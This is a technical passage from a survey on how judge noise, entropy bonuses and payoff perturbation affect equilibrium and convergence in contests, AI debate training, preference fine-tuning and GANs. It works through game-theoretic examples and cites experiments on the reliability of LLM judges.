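Economists have studied the other kind of noise in contests, where people spend effort on winning a prize and luck partly decides who gets it. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers competing for a promotion. Each worker's output is effort μ plus a random amount, and the higher output wins W₁ while the lower gets W₂. For a debate, read "output" as how strong an argument seems to the judge. Effort costs C(μ), and in a symmetric equilibrium both sides choose the μ at which

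C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the added burden of a little more effort. On the right, g(0) is the probability density of both sides having equal luck, which measures how often a slight improvement would change the result. More noise spreads the margins out, so close results become rarer and extra effort is less likely to change who wins. If each side's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π).

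If the prize difference is 1 and effort μ reduces a player's payoff by μ²/2, equilibrium effort is about 0.28 when σ = 1 and 0.14 when σ = 2, so doubling the noise halves the effort. Flips also reduce effort when exerting it lowers a player's payoff, because they shrink the prize difference from W₁ − W₂ to J(W₁ − W₂). If 20 per cent of verdicts were flipped, effort at σ = 1 would fall from 0.28 to 0.17.

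Language models don't tire, so the closest equivalents to a "cost" of effort are penalties for length, limits on reasoning, and penalties for moving away from the reference model. Where none of these applies, noise may slow learning without reducing the effort the debaters eventually make.

Without effort costs, the game can still change, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the chances in the short-or-full game come from differences in strength plus normal noise, and the noise doubles. The chances then move towards one half, to about 0.34, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.45. Their distance from one half shrinks by a different factor in lopsided matchups than in close ones, so the new chances no longer have the form a + Jv. Even so, the proposer's share of short answers falls only from 33 to 32 per cent.

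The variance of the noise can be a poor guide to its effect on effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compared noise that clusters around zero with noise that clusters at the extremes of the same range. The second has three times the variance, yet two contestants exert equal effort under either. With two players, effort depends on how often both draw nearly equal noise, which happens equally often in both cases. A judge that is occasionally far off may therefore preserve more incentive than one that is always slightly off, even if its scores vary more.

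### A very precise judge can force debaters to randomise

Less noise strengthens the incentive to try, but only up to a point. In a footnote, Lazear and Rosen warn that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor". With σ = 0.2 in the example above, the formula implies that each side puts in effort worth almost the whole prize for a 50% chance of winning it. Either side would do better by not competing, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium.

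A contest that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 shows where the change happens. One side spends x, the other spends y, and the first wins a prize Q with probability

xᴿ / (xᴿ + yᴿ)

The exponent R measures how decisively the judge rewards extra effort. Drugov and Ryvkin explain that R is the inverse of a noise scale, so a high R means a precise judge. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that when R is at most 2, each side spends a fixed amount in equilibrium, x = y = RQ/4. Above 2, spending that amount would give each side a negative expected payoff, so both have to choose their spending at random.

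| R | Chance of winning with twice the opponent's effort | Each side's equilibrium effort for a prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.89 | Random, averaging 0.5 |
| Infinite | 1 | Random, uniform between 0 and 1 |

The threshold arises because two contestants cannot both win more than half the time. A contestant who wins with probability s and whose effort is a best reply spends RQs(1 − s), which is worthwhile only if s is at least 1 − 1/R. When R is above 2, this minimum exceeds one half, so the effort cannot be worthwhile for both. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses this argument to rule out a deterministic equilibrium for any number of contestants. One side giving up is not an equilibrium either, because the other would then cut its effort to almost nothing, and the first would gain by competing again.

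Baye and colleagues work out a small case in which the prize is 3, R is 3, and bids must be whole numbers. In equilibrium, each side bids 0 with probability 1/7, and 1 or 2 with probability 3/7 each, for an expected gain of 3/14. They also use the theory to explain an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which people competed for a prize of eight dollars. At R = 1, the predicted average spend was 2 dollars and people spent 2.24. At R = 3, the deterministic formula predicted 6 dollars but people spent 3.34, which fits the random equilibrium, where the average cannot exceed 4. People did spend more when the contest was more precise, but the increase was much smaller than the formula implied.

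Some noise can even increase total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin cite Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy's result that effort peaks at the smallest amount of noise that still allows a deterministic equilibrium in which everyone competes. They also cite Wang's finding that the best amount of noise grows as contestants become more unequal. The weaker side has little reason to try if a precise judge will almost always detect its weakness. By analogy, a critic much weaker than its proposer might try harder before a slightly noisy judge. None of the experiments discussed so far tested this prediction on trained debaters.

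Equilibrium is also harder to reach when players must randomise. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyses another family of contests with the same split between deterministic and random equilibria. Where randomising is necessary, players who keep adjusting to each other's latest choice move away from the symmetric point.

### Being right and being persuasive

Debaters can divide their effort between finding the right answer and making any answer sound convincing, although contest theory treats effort as a single quantity. Noise in the judge's impression reduces the return on both. Suppose a unit of checking adds 1 to an argument's apparent strength and a unit of polish adds 2, each with its own quadratic cost as before. At σ = 1, debaters put 0.28 into checking and 0.56 into polish. At σ = 2, they put in 0.14 and 0.28. Doubling the noise halves both, so polish still accounts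 for the same share of an argument's apparent strength. Reducing that share requires correcting a systematic error in the judge so that it gives polish less weight.

*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) models a court that hears evidence from two sides, each of which spends resources to produce it. The verdict depends on the truth, the court's biases and the resources spent. Even the side that is right has to spend resources to find evidence.

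Tullock's formula can account for the truth by counting the honest side's effort double. At R = 1, each side's equilibrium effort is worth 0.22 of the prize, and the honest side wins 67 per cent of the time. Halving R to 0.5 makes the verdict noisier, lowering each side's effort to 0.12 of the prize and the honest side's win rate to 59 per cent. If the proposer is honest when its answer is correct and the critic is honest otherwise, the judge's discriminating power falls from 0.33 to 0.17. Both sides cut their effort equally, which by itself would leave the win rates unchanged. The judge becomes less informative only because the noise weakens the advantage of being right.

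Verdicts may also look noisy to debaters because they don't know the judge's leanings. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, a formula like Tullock's arises when the two sides are unsure of the court's prior beliefs. If they know those beliefs exactly, a side that outspends the other by enough is certain to win. Debaters trained with a frozen judge can learn its leanings from thousands of verdicts, so this uncertainty would probably shrink during training. The contest would then reward advantages more decisively, including advantages in persuasion.

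Real critics make both kinds of effort. Late in Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the question. The quibbles sometimes won it some of the votes, but seldom a majority.

### When debaters need to randomise

Noise in the verdict does not by itself give debaters a reason to randomise; in the short-or-full game, they have to randomise because neither sees the other's choice. If the critic reads the answer before deciding what to attack, it attacks gaps in a short answer and details in a full one. The proposer then wins 20 per cent of the time with a short answer and 40 per cent with a full one, so it always writes a full answer. If the critic had to commit to an attack first, it would choose gaps, and the proposer would reply with a full answer and win 70 per cent of the time. Each player does better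 by moving second. When they choose simultaneously and both play their best strategies, the proposer wins 53.3 per cent of the time, which is between those two results.

The same reasoning shows why, as Condon and colleagues noted, debaters who see everything the other has said don't need to randomise. They can work backward from the last turn, finding the best statement after each possible history, then using those results to find the best statement one turn earlier, and so on to the start. This procedure, called backward induction, needs only one best choice at each step. A noisy verdict changes the averages being compared but not the method. When 20 per cent of verdicts are flipped, the proposer that moves first still writes a full answer and now wins 44 per cent of the time.

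If debaters make their statements simultaneously, as Irving and colleagues suggested, they may need mixed strategies, which are harder to learn. Irving and colleagues also suggested holding a second debate with the order reversed, which avoids this problem.

Even when debaters take turns, they may need to randomize if one knows something the other can't see. Suppose a proposer's key step is sound half the time and only the proposer knows when. If the step is unsound, the proposer can bluff by asserting it anyway, or hedge and win 30 per cent of the time. The critic can then challenge an assertion or let it stand. An unchallenged assertion wins 70 per cent of the time, a challenged sound one always wins, and a challenged unsound one always loses. If the proposer never bluffed, the critic would never challenge, so bluffing would work better than hedging. But the critic would always challenge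 a proposer that always bluffed, and every bluff would lose. In equilibrium, the proposer bluffs 3/7 of the time when its step is unsound, and the critic challenges 4/7 of all assertions.

Kenton and colleagues' debates fall between these cases, because the critic can see the proposer's solution but not its reasoning. The proposer might therefore benefit from being unpredictable about where it takes shortcuts, if the critic cannot find them by reading. When the researchers matched players from nearby points in training, win rates were fairly stable after about 40 per cent of the run, with no clear cycles. This is consistent with visible turns making mixing mostly unnecessary, but the players may also have stopped improving.

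### Judges with cyclic preferences

A judge that compares answers directly may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each answer usually loses to one of the others. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time and C beats A 80 per cent of the time. If both debaters choose at once, in equilibrium each gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. If only A is correct, each debater therefore gives a wrong answer two thirds of the time. Randomly flipping verdicts shrinks the three margins by the same factor and leaves this mix unchanged. If the debaters take turns instead, the second can always pick an answer that is more likely to win.

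Noise alone cannot create such a cycle in the win rates if the judge gives each answer a fixed strength and adds independent noise from the same distribution. The strongest answer is then the favorite against every rival. But noise can easily create a cycle when each pair of answers is judged only once. If three answers are equally good and each verdict is a fair coin toss, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) makes the related point that variable choices are not in themselves irrational. A chooser might have one fixed ranking and make errors, or might switch between several rankings.

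Language-model judges vary widely in how often their preferences form cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed cycles on 21 to 23 per cent, close to the rate for coin tosses. Much of the cycling came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, but some cycles remained even where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences didn't depend on the order. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

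Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples formed cycles, but across all four criteria, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is higher partly because eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 2 per cent rate means about one cycle per document on average. It matters more that the cycles were concentrated, with 30 per cent of one judge's triples cyclic on the worst document.

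These rates don't measure how many cycles would survive repeated verdicts. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this more directly by asking seven open-weight models for the same comparisons many times. If the choices came from a single ranking plus independent noise, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as it beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All seven models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A model can violate the condition without producing a cycle, but the researchers found cycles too. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

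Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, which would make cycles a product of randomness inside the judge. If a judge draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Averaging more verdicts would only measure this cycle more precisely. Picking judges at random from a panel with these three rankings would create the same cycle, even though each judge was consistent. The explanation is incomplete, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the statistical fit needed only one ranking.

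These experiments compared answers or choices without a debate, so they don't show how often cycles arise when a critic is arguing. A judge that only decides whether one proposer's answer is correct doesn't compare rival answers. Its debaters can still face a cycle of best replies, as in the short-or-full game, where the critic's best attack on either answer makes the other answer the better choice. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models after they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders. A debater that learns one general style for every question may therefore meet fewer cycles than one that adapts its answer to each question.

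## Entropy bonuses and payoff perturbation in small games

A small, deliberate change to the payoffs can stop learners from circling an equilibrium, but random errors in the verdict do not. Games small enough to solve exactly show how this works and what its drawbacks are.

### Why learners circle an equilibrium

The two-step game from the introduction, in which the critic tries to attack the step the proposer left weak, is known as matching pennies. Let x be the proposer's lean, meaning the probability that it leaves the first step weak minus the probability that it leaves the second step weak. Let y be the critic's lean, meaning the probability that it attacks the first step minus the probability that it attacks the second. The critic's expected payoff is then xy, and the proposer's is −xy.

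Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step, of size η, in the direction that raises their own payoff:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring the two equations and adding them gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

so the players move further from even odds with every update. If η = 0.1 and the proposer starts with a lean of 0.4 against an even-handed critic, the players go once round the equilibrium in 63 updates and come back with a lean of about 0.55. Exploitability in this game is |x| + |y|, so it has risen from 0.4 to 0.55 over the circle.

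Smaller updates slow the outward spiral but don't turn it inwards. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the limit of infinitely small updates. It proves that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, again and again. The theorem covers a large family of methods called follow-the-regularised-leader, in which a player maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. The penalty doesn't stop the cycling because it is subtracted only once, while the payoffs keep accumulating.

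Randomly flipping verdicts only multiplies the expected payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant, and the theorem also holds after those changes. Flipping 20 per cent of verdicts in each direction would therefore slow the players' circling but not stop it.

### A pull towards an anchor

Now suppose that each player also loses a little for leaning either way, so that the proposer's payoff is −xy − (τ/2)x² and the critic's is xy − (τ/2)y². The updates become

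new x = x − η(y + τx)

new y = y + η(x − τy)

and each one multiplies x² + y² by (1 − ητ)² + η². With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, this factor is 0.97, and 63 updates bring the distance from even odds down from 0.4 to about 0.16. The players still circle, but inwards. At this step size, a pull weaker than about 0.05 would not overcome the outward drift, so a weaker pull needs smaller steps.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, developed a general version called magnetic mirror descent. Each player maximises

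expected payoff − τ × KL(π, ref)

where π is the player's strategy, ref is a fixed strategy that acts as an anchor (or "magnet"), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two strategies are identical. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the pull is equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight τ. If the anchor is the model that training started from, it is the reference-model penalty from the introduction.

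Each update also includes a charge for moving far from the current strategy. The best next strategy then has a simple form:

next π(a) ∝ [π(a) × ref(a)^(ητ) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

Here q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy, and ∝ means that the player rescales the results to add up to one. The factor e^(ηq(a)) shifts probability towards actions with higher expected payoffs, while the terms with τ pull the strategy towards the anchor. Suppose the proposer leaves the first step weak 70 per cent of the time and the critic attacks that step 60 per cent of the time. With η = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a uniform anchor, one update lowers the proposer's 70 per cent to 68.8 per cent. With τ = 0, it would fall to 69.2 per cent.

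This small difference, repeated at every update, is enough to make the current strategies converge. Sokota and colleagues proved that they converge exponentially fast if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In the two-step game, L = 1. With the largest permitted step, the distance from the resting point is guaranteed to halve within about 18 updates at τ = 0.2 and 70 at τ = 0.1. There is no guarantee at τ = 0.

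The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses action a with probability proportional to ref(a) × e^(q(a)/τ). Players therefore favour better actions without always choosing the best one.

Games with several turns and hidden information are harder. For these games, the proof for magnetic mirror descent requires a way of representing strategies that standard reinforcement learning doesn't use. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a weaker result for a more conventional method. It guarantees that some strategy during training comes close to the regularised equilibrium, but that strategy need not be the last one.

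### The price of a fixed anchor

In the two-step game, a uniform anchor costs nothing because the equilibrium is itself uniform. The short-or-full game from the previous section is more typical. There, an entropy bonus for both players moves the resting point away from the equilibrium, which is in the last row:

| Entropy bonus τ | Proposer writes a short answer | Critic attacks gaps | Exploitability without the bonus |
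|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 33.0% | 48.4% | 0.013 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 0 |

At τ = 0.1, the critic attacks gaps too often, so a new proposer that always wrote full answers would win 55.5 per cent of the time instead of the equilibrium 53.3. Halving the bonus roughly halves the exploitability but slows convergence. A designer could lower τ gradually during training, but Abe and colleagues (2022) warn that the step size would have to fall with it, making learning very slow.

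Another solution is to keep the pull strong and move the anchor. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) let the players settle, make the resting point the new anchor, and repeat. They prove that the resting points converge to an equilibrium of the original game. This works because each better anchor distorts the game less, and an anchor already at equilibrium doesn't distort it at all.

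*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) bounds the exploitability that remains at the resting point. If the anchor's exploitability is ε and the largest payoff is R, the bound is ε + R√(4ε/τ), which equals 0.21 when ε = 0.01, R = 1 and τ = 1. The bound is loose, but it falls to zero as ε does.

DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego, moves its anchor in this way. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop with three steps:

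1. Change the payoffs. A player that uses an action more often than its anchor does pays τ × log(π(a)/ref(a)), and its opponent receives that amount, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn until they settle.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new anchors.

Matching pennies illustrates the loop. Both anchors begin by choosing heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and τ is 0.2. After the first round, one player chooses heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent, which lowers exploitability from about 2 to 1.27. It falls to about 0.28 after the second round and 0.05 after the third. The players end up close to even odds even though the pull toward the anchors never weakens.

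DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on an online platform. Its training left small probabilities on bad moves, because the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Some of the randomness that had helped DeepNash learn made it play worse, so the researchers removed unlikely moves from its strategy during both training and play.

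Theoretical support for moving the anchor varies by method. *NashDreamer* (2026), which compares DeepNash's approach with magnetic mirror descent, reports that magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence proof when its anchor, called the magnet, changes or when the pull toward it gradually weakens.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

The proofs so far assume that each player sees its exact expected payoffs, but a debater sees noisy verdicts. Abe and colleagues designed their 2022 method, whose payoff term appears in the introduction, to handle such noise. They proved that the current strategies still converge to the perturbed resting point if the noise averages to zero, extreme noise is rare enough, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes that no action's probability drops below some positive floor. A systematic error in the judge doesn't average to zero, so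 the proof doesn't cover it.

Their experiments used four games. One was biased rock-paper-scissors with payoffs between −3 and 3, and another was a five-action game with many equilibria. The other two had 25 and 100 actions, with payoffs drawn from a standard normal distribution. At each update, the experimenters added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action's payoff. They ran 100 instances of each game and compared their method with two baselines. The first, multiplicative weights, raises each action's probability in proportion to how well it does. The second, an "optimistic" variant of the first, also treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones.

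With exact payoffs, the optimistic variant converged in all four games. With noise, both baselines first oscillated and then stayed far from equilibrium. The optimistic variant probably failed because it relies on changes between successive payoffs, and noise changes the payoffs even when the players' strategies stay the same. The perturbed method did better than both baselines in every game. It settled faster with a fixed anchor but reached a much lower exploitability with a moving one.

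Noise made the moving-anchor method much slower. Abe and colleagues moved the anchor every 100 updates at a step size of 0.1 when payoffs were exact, but every 20,000 updates at a step size of 0.001 when payoffs were noisy.

Debate training gives much noisier and less complete feedback than these experiments did. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the noise was a sixtieth of the range of payoffs. To measure a win rate near one half that precisely, a judge would have to give about 900 independent verdicts. The players also learned the approximate payoff of every action at each update, whereas a debater receives verdicts only on the arguments it wrote.

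Later papers proved worst-case convergence rates for such methods. In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024) moved the anchor at regular intervals and bounded a quantity that equals exploitability in simple two-player zero-sum games. After T updates, the bound is proportional to ln T/√T with exact payoffs and to ln T/T^(1/10) with noisy ones. In *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) improved these rates to roughly 1/T and 1/T^(1/7) by pulling the players towards a weighted average of the current anchor and the first one, so that the target moves more gradually.

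Noise greatly increases the number of updates needed to tighten these bounds. Ignoring logarithms, halving the newer bound takes twice as many updates with exact payoffs but 2⁷ = 128 times as many with noisy ones. Halving the older bound with noisy payoffs takes 1,024 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and convergence may be faster in real games. In tests on random games with 50 actions per player, again with noise of 0.1, the newer method was only slightly better than the older one. Its advantage was much larger in a second game, taken from earlier work as a hard case.

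### Entropy in larger games

Researchers long doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning could handle games with hidden information, because of the cycling, so they built more elaborate methods that train against averages or collections of past opponents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether these methods were necessary. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of distinct situations, including a version of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They then did 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms.

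The elaborate methods did not outperform three generic ones: magnetic mirror descent and two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and PPG. A policy-gradient algorithm directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The method behind DeepNash matched the generic algorithms in a few cases but usually did worse.

The size of the entropy bonus had a large effect. On average, the generic algorithms were least exploitable with bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults come from problems with a single learner, where no opponent is trying to predict its choices. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have dismissed PPO partly because they ran it with too little entropy.

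This is good evidence that plain self-play can work with enough entropy, though only for games like these. Four of the five games resemble each other, every run stopped after ten million steps, and Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established that their hypothesis is true. The methods that lost might also do better with other settings.

An entropy bonus can be too large. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained PPO to play a card game with entropy bonuses of different sizes. Without a bonus, PPO's choices became steadily more predictable during training. It played best with a bonus of 0.05 and worse with larger ones, presumably because it chose too many bad moves.

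### Exchanging flips for entropy

Random flips do not create a pull towards an anchor, but they strengthen one that is already there. Since flips turn a clean winning chance of v into a + Jv, as in the previous section, a proposer with an entropy bonus of weight τ maximises

a + Jv + τ × entropy = a + J × (v + (τ/J) × entropy)

The constant a and the positive factor J don't affect which strategy is best, so the proposer and the critic both behave as if the verdicts were clean and the bonus were τ/J. With 20 per cent of verdicts flipped each way, J = 0.6, so a bonus of 0.06 acts like one of 0.1. In the short-or-full game, it produces exactly the strategies in the 0.1 row of the table.

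A designer who ignores the flips will get more randomness than intended. At J = 0.6, a bonus of 0.1 acts like a bonus of 0.167, which raises the exploitability of the resting point, measured with clean verdicts, from 0.026 to 0.047. Multiplying the intended bonus by J corrects this. The same correction applies to a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

If the players see expected payoffs, the equivalence also holds throughout learning. In the update for magnetic mirror descent, flips replace q(a) with Jq(a) plus a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The update is then the same as one without flips that uses step size ηJ and pull τ/J. For example, a run with η = 0.1, τ = 0.06 and J = 0.6 follows the same path as a run without flips with η = 0.06 and τ = 0.1.

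The equivalence fails if τ is zero, because τ/J is then zero too and flips cannot replace a missing bonus. It also fails if the flip rate depends on the argument, because the flips then change which strategy is best.

The formula does not account for the limited number of verdicts in a real update. When a debate is nearly even, a single verdict has almost the same variance with or without flips, but the difference between two strategies is multiplied by J. Detecting it therefore takes about 1/J² times as many verdicts, or 2.8 times at J = 0.6. Raising the entropy bonus on clean verdicts would not require these extra verdicts.

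Algorithms that rescale rewards also change the exchange rate. The advantage formula in the introduction divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If the judge averages enough verdicts that the remaining spread comes from real differences between answers, flips shrink that spread by the same factor J, and the division cancels their effect. A bonus of 0.06 added after the division then still acts like 0.06. If chance accounts for most of the spread, the division cancels little and the rate stays near 1/J. Rudolph and colleagues ran PPO with its default rescaling of advantages, so their range of 0.05 to 0.2 doesn't translate directly into winning probability.

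### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

The payoff perturbations described so far are fixed formulas that make a mixed strategy easier to reach, and none of them requires a random number. Follow-the-perturbed-leader has a similar name but uses random draws. A player adds up what each action would have earned against the opponent's past play, adds a random number to each total, and chooses the action with the highest sum.

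Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to debate in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They treat every possible statement as an action, so there are too many actions to list. They therefore assume an "oracle" that can find the best reply to an opponent's past play without searching through them all, and suggest that a language model might serve as one.

Their theory measures success by regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned than the player did over the same rounds. Earlier work showed that an efficient method with only exact best replies can't in general keep regret below the order of √N, where N is the number of actions. If the oracle can reply to randomly perturbed totals, regret after T rounds is on the order of √(T ln N). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰, but ln N is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, regret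 per round would fall to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

Low regret brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but it doesn't guarantee the same for their current strategies. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each action has exactly the same probability as under follow-the-regularised-leader with an entropy penalty, one of the methods that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved can cycle. Random draws therefore make the search manageable but don't provide last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium.

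Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, as both debaters and the judge. The debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. One debater argued for the correct answer to a question about the passage, and the other argued for a tempting wrong answer. The debate ran for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability that each answer was right, and the debaters saw these probabilities before continuing.

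The experiment compared four conditions on 100 questions. In the first, the control, the models always chose their most probable next word. In the second, the experimenters added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the figures each debater saw. In the third, the debaters sampled their words at a temperature of 0.8. The fourth combined the noise with the sampling. The last three conditions all produced more correct verdicts than the control, but only the combined condition's improvement was statistically significant at the usual threshold (one-tailed p = 0.045).

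This is weak evidence. A standard correction for comparing three noisy conditions would require a p-value below about 0.017. The experiment also involved no training. The noise changed what the debaters read during a single debate, whereas in follow-the-perturbed-leader it changes how a player responds to a long history of play. Part of the improvement came from the judge declining fewer questions.

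### Preference learning as a game

Language models already play a simpler game of this kind in some forms of fine-tuning. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, a judge says which answer it prefers, and training seeks an equilibrium between the copies. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues give preference-based fine-tuning, citing work by Munos and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, as a case where averaging strategies over training would cost extra memory or computation. In Munos and colleagues' version, each copy also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so it maximises

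chance of winning − β × KL(π, ref)

This is the objective of magnetic mirror descent, with the reference model as the anchor and β as the strength of the pull toward it. Sokota and colleagues' convergence result covers non-uniform anchors, so it applies to a small game of this form.

The cyclic judge from the previous section usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Without a penalty, each player chooses A, the only correct answer, a third of the time. Suppose the reference model gives A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. With the penalty at β = 0.3, the players settle at 49 per cent for A, 21 for B and 29 for C.

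The players are right more often than at the unpenalised equilibrium, but they are easier to beat, because an opponent that always answered C would win 61 per cent of the time. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the reference model. If that model instead chose C 60 per cent of the time and A and B 20 per cent each, the same penalty would make the players settle just as reliably, but they would choose the correct answer only 13 per cent of the time.

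## Noise in image generators and image classifiers trained against an adversary

Image researchers were adding noise to adversarial training before Irving and colleagues proposed debate. They mostly worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to estimate whether an image is real or generated, while the generator turns random numbers into images and learns to fool the discriminator. The discriminator is therefore a kind of judge, but it keeps learning, whereas the judge in debate training is normally frozen.

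Ideally, the generator eventually produces the same range of images as the real data, and the discriminator does no better than chance at telling the two apart. In practice, training often diverges, or the generator produces only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse.

### A network with one parameter on each side

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. Every real "image" is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives each number x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely generated". It tries to maximise

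f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and the generator tries to minimise the same quantity. At the only equilibrium, θ and ψ are both zero.

Suppose θ starts positive. The discriminator raises ψ, which pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ is at its largest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the same thing happens with the signs reversed. Up to a constant, the discriminator's payoff near equilibrium is ψθ/2, half the critic's payoff in the two-step game of the previous section, so the players circle for the same reason.

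Two numbers called eigenvalues describe the motion near equilibrium when updates are very small. Their real part gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here they are ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i, so the real part is zero and the players circle at a constant distance. With larger simultaneous updates, the players drift outwards, as in the two-step game.

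Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number, real or generated, before the discriminator sees it. Mescheder and colleagues show that the eigenvalues become

f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²) = −σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − 1/4)

The real part is negative for any positive σ, so the players converge if they start close enough and take small enough steps.

| Noise σ | Eigenvalues | What the players do |
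|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circle indefinitely |
| 0.5 | −0.06 ± 0.50i | Spiral in, 55 per cent closer after each turn |
| 1 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | Spiral in, 97 per cent closer after each turn |
| 1.41 | −0.5 (twice) | Settle without circling, at the fastest rate |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Settle without circling, but more slowly |

The noise works because f is curved. When ψ is far from zero, the discriminator is steep and its classifications are confident. A confident wrong classification lowers its score more than an equally confident right one raises it. Noise makes some classifications wrong, so steepness lowers the score by about σ²ψ²/4 on average. This penalty pulls ψ towards an anchor at zero, like the pulls in the previous section, but it acts on only one player. If f were a straight line, f″(0) would be zero, the noise would average out, and the players would keep circling.

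### Noise on the inputs or on the labels

*Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (Sønderby, Caballero et al., 2016) proposed this input noise, calling it instance noise, for a different reason. Early in training, real and generated images hardly overlap, so many different discriminators can separate them almost perfectly, and each may push the generator in a different direction. Noise blurs the two sets until they overlap, which leaves a single best discriminator. Sønderby and colleagues added the noise while training a network to sharpen low-resolution images, gradually reduced it, and found that it helped the network converge.

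They contrasted this with label noise, which randomly flips some of the "real" and "generated" labels that the discriminator learns from. Label noise makes the discriminator's task harder, but it penalises all near-perfect discriminators almost equally, so it doesn't favour any of them.

Label noise slows the circling without stopping it, as flipped verdicts do in the two-step game. In the one-parameter example, flipping 20 per cent of labels in each direction shrinks the eigenvalues from ±0.5i to ±0.3i and leaves their real part at zero.

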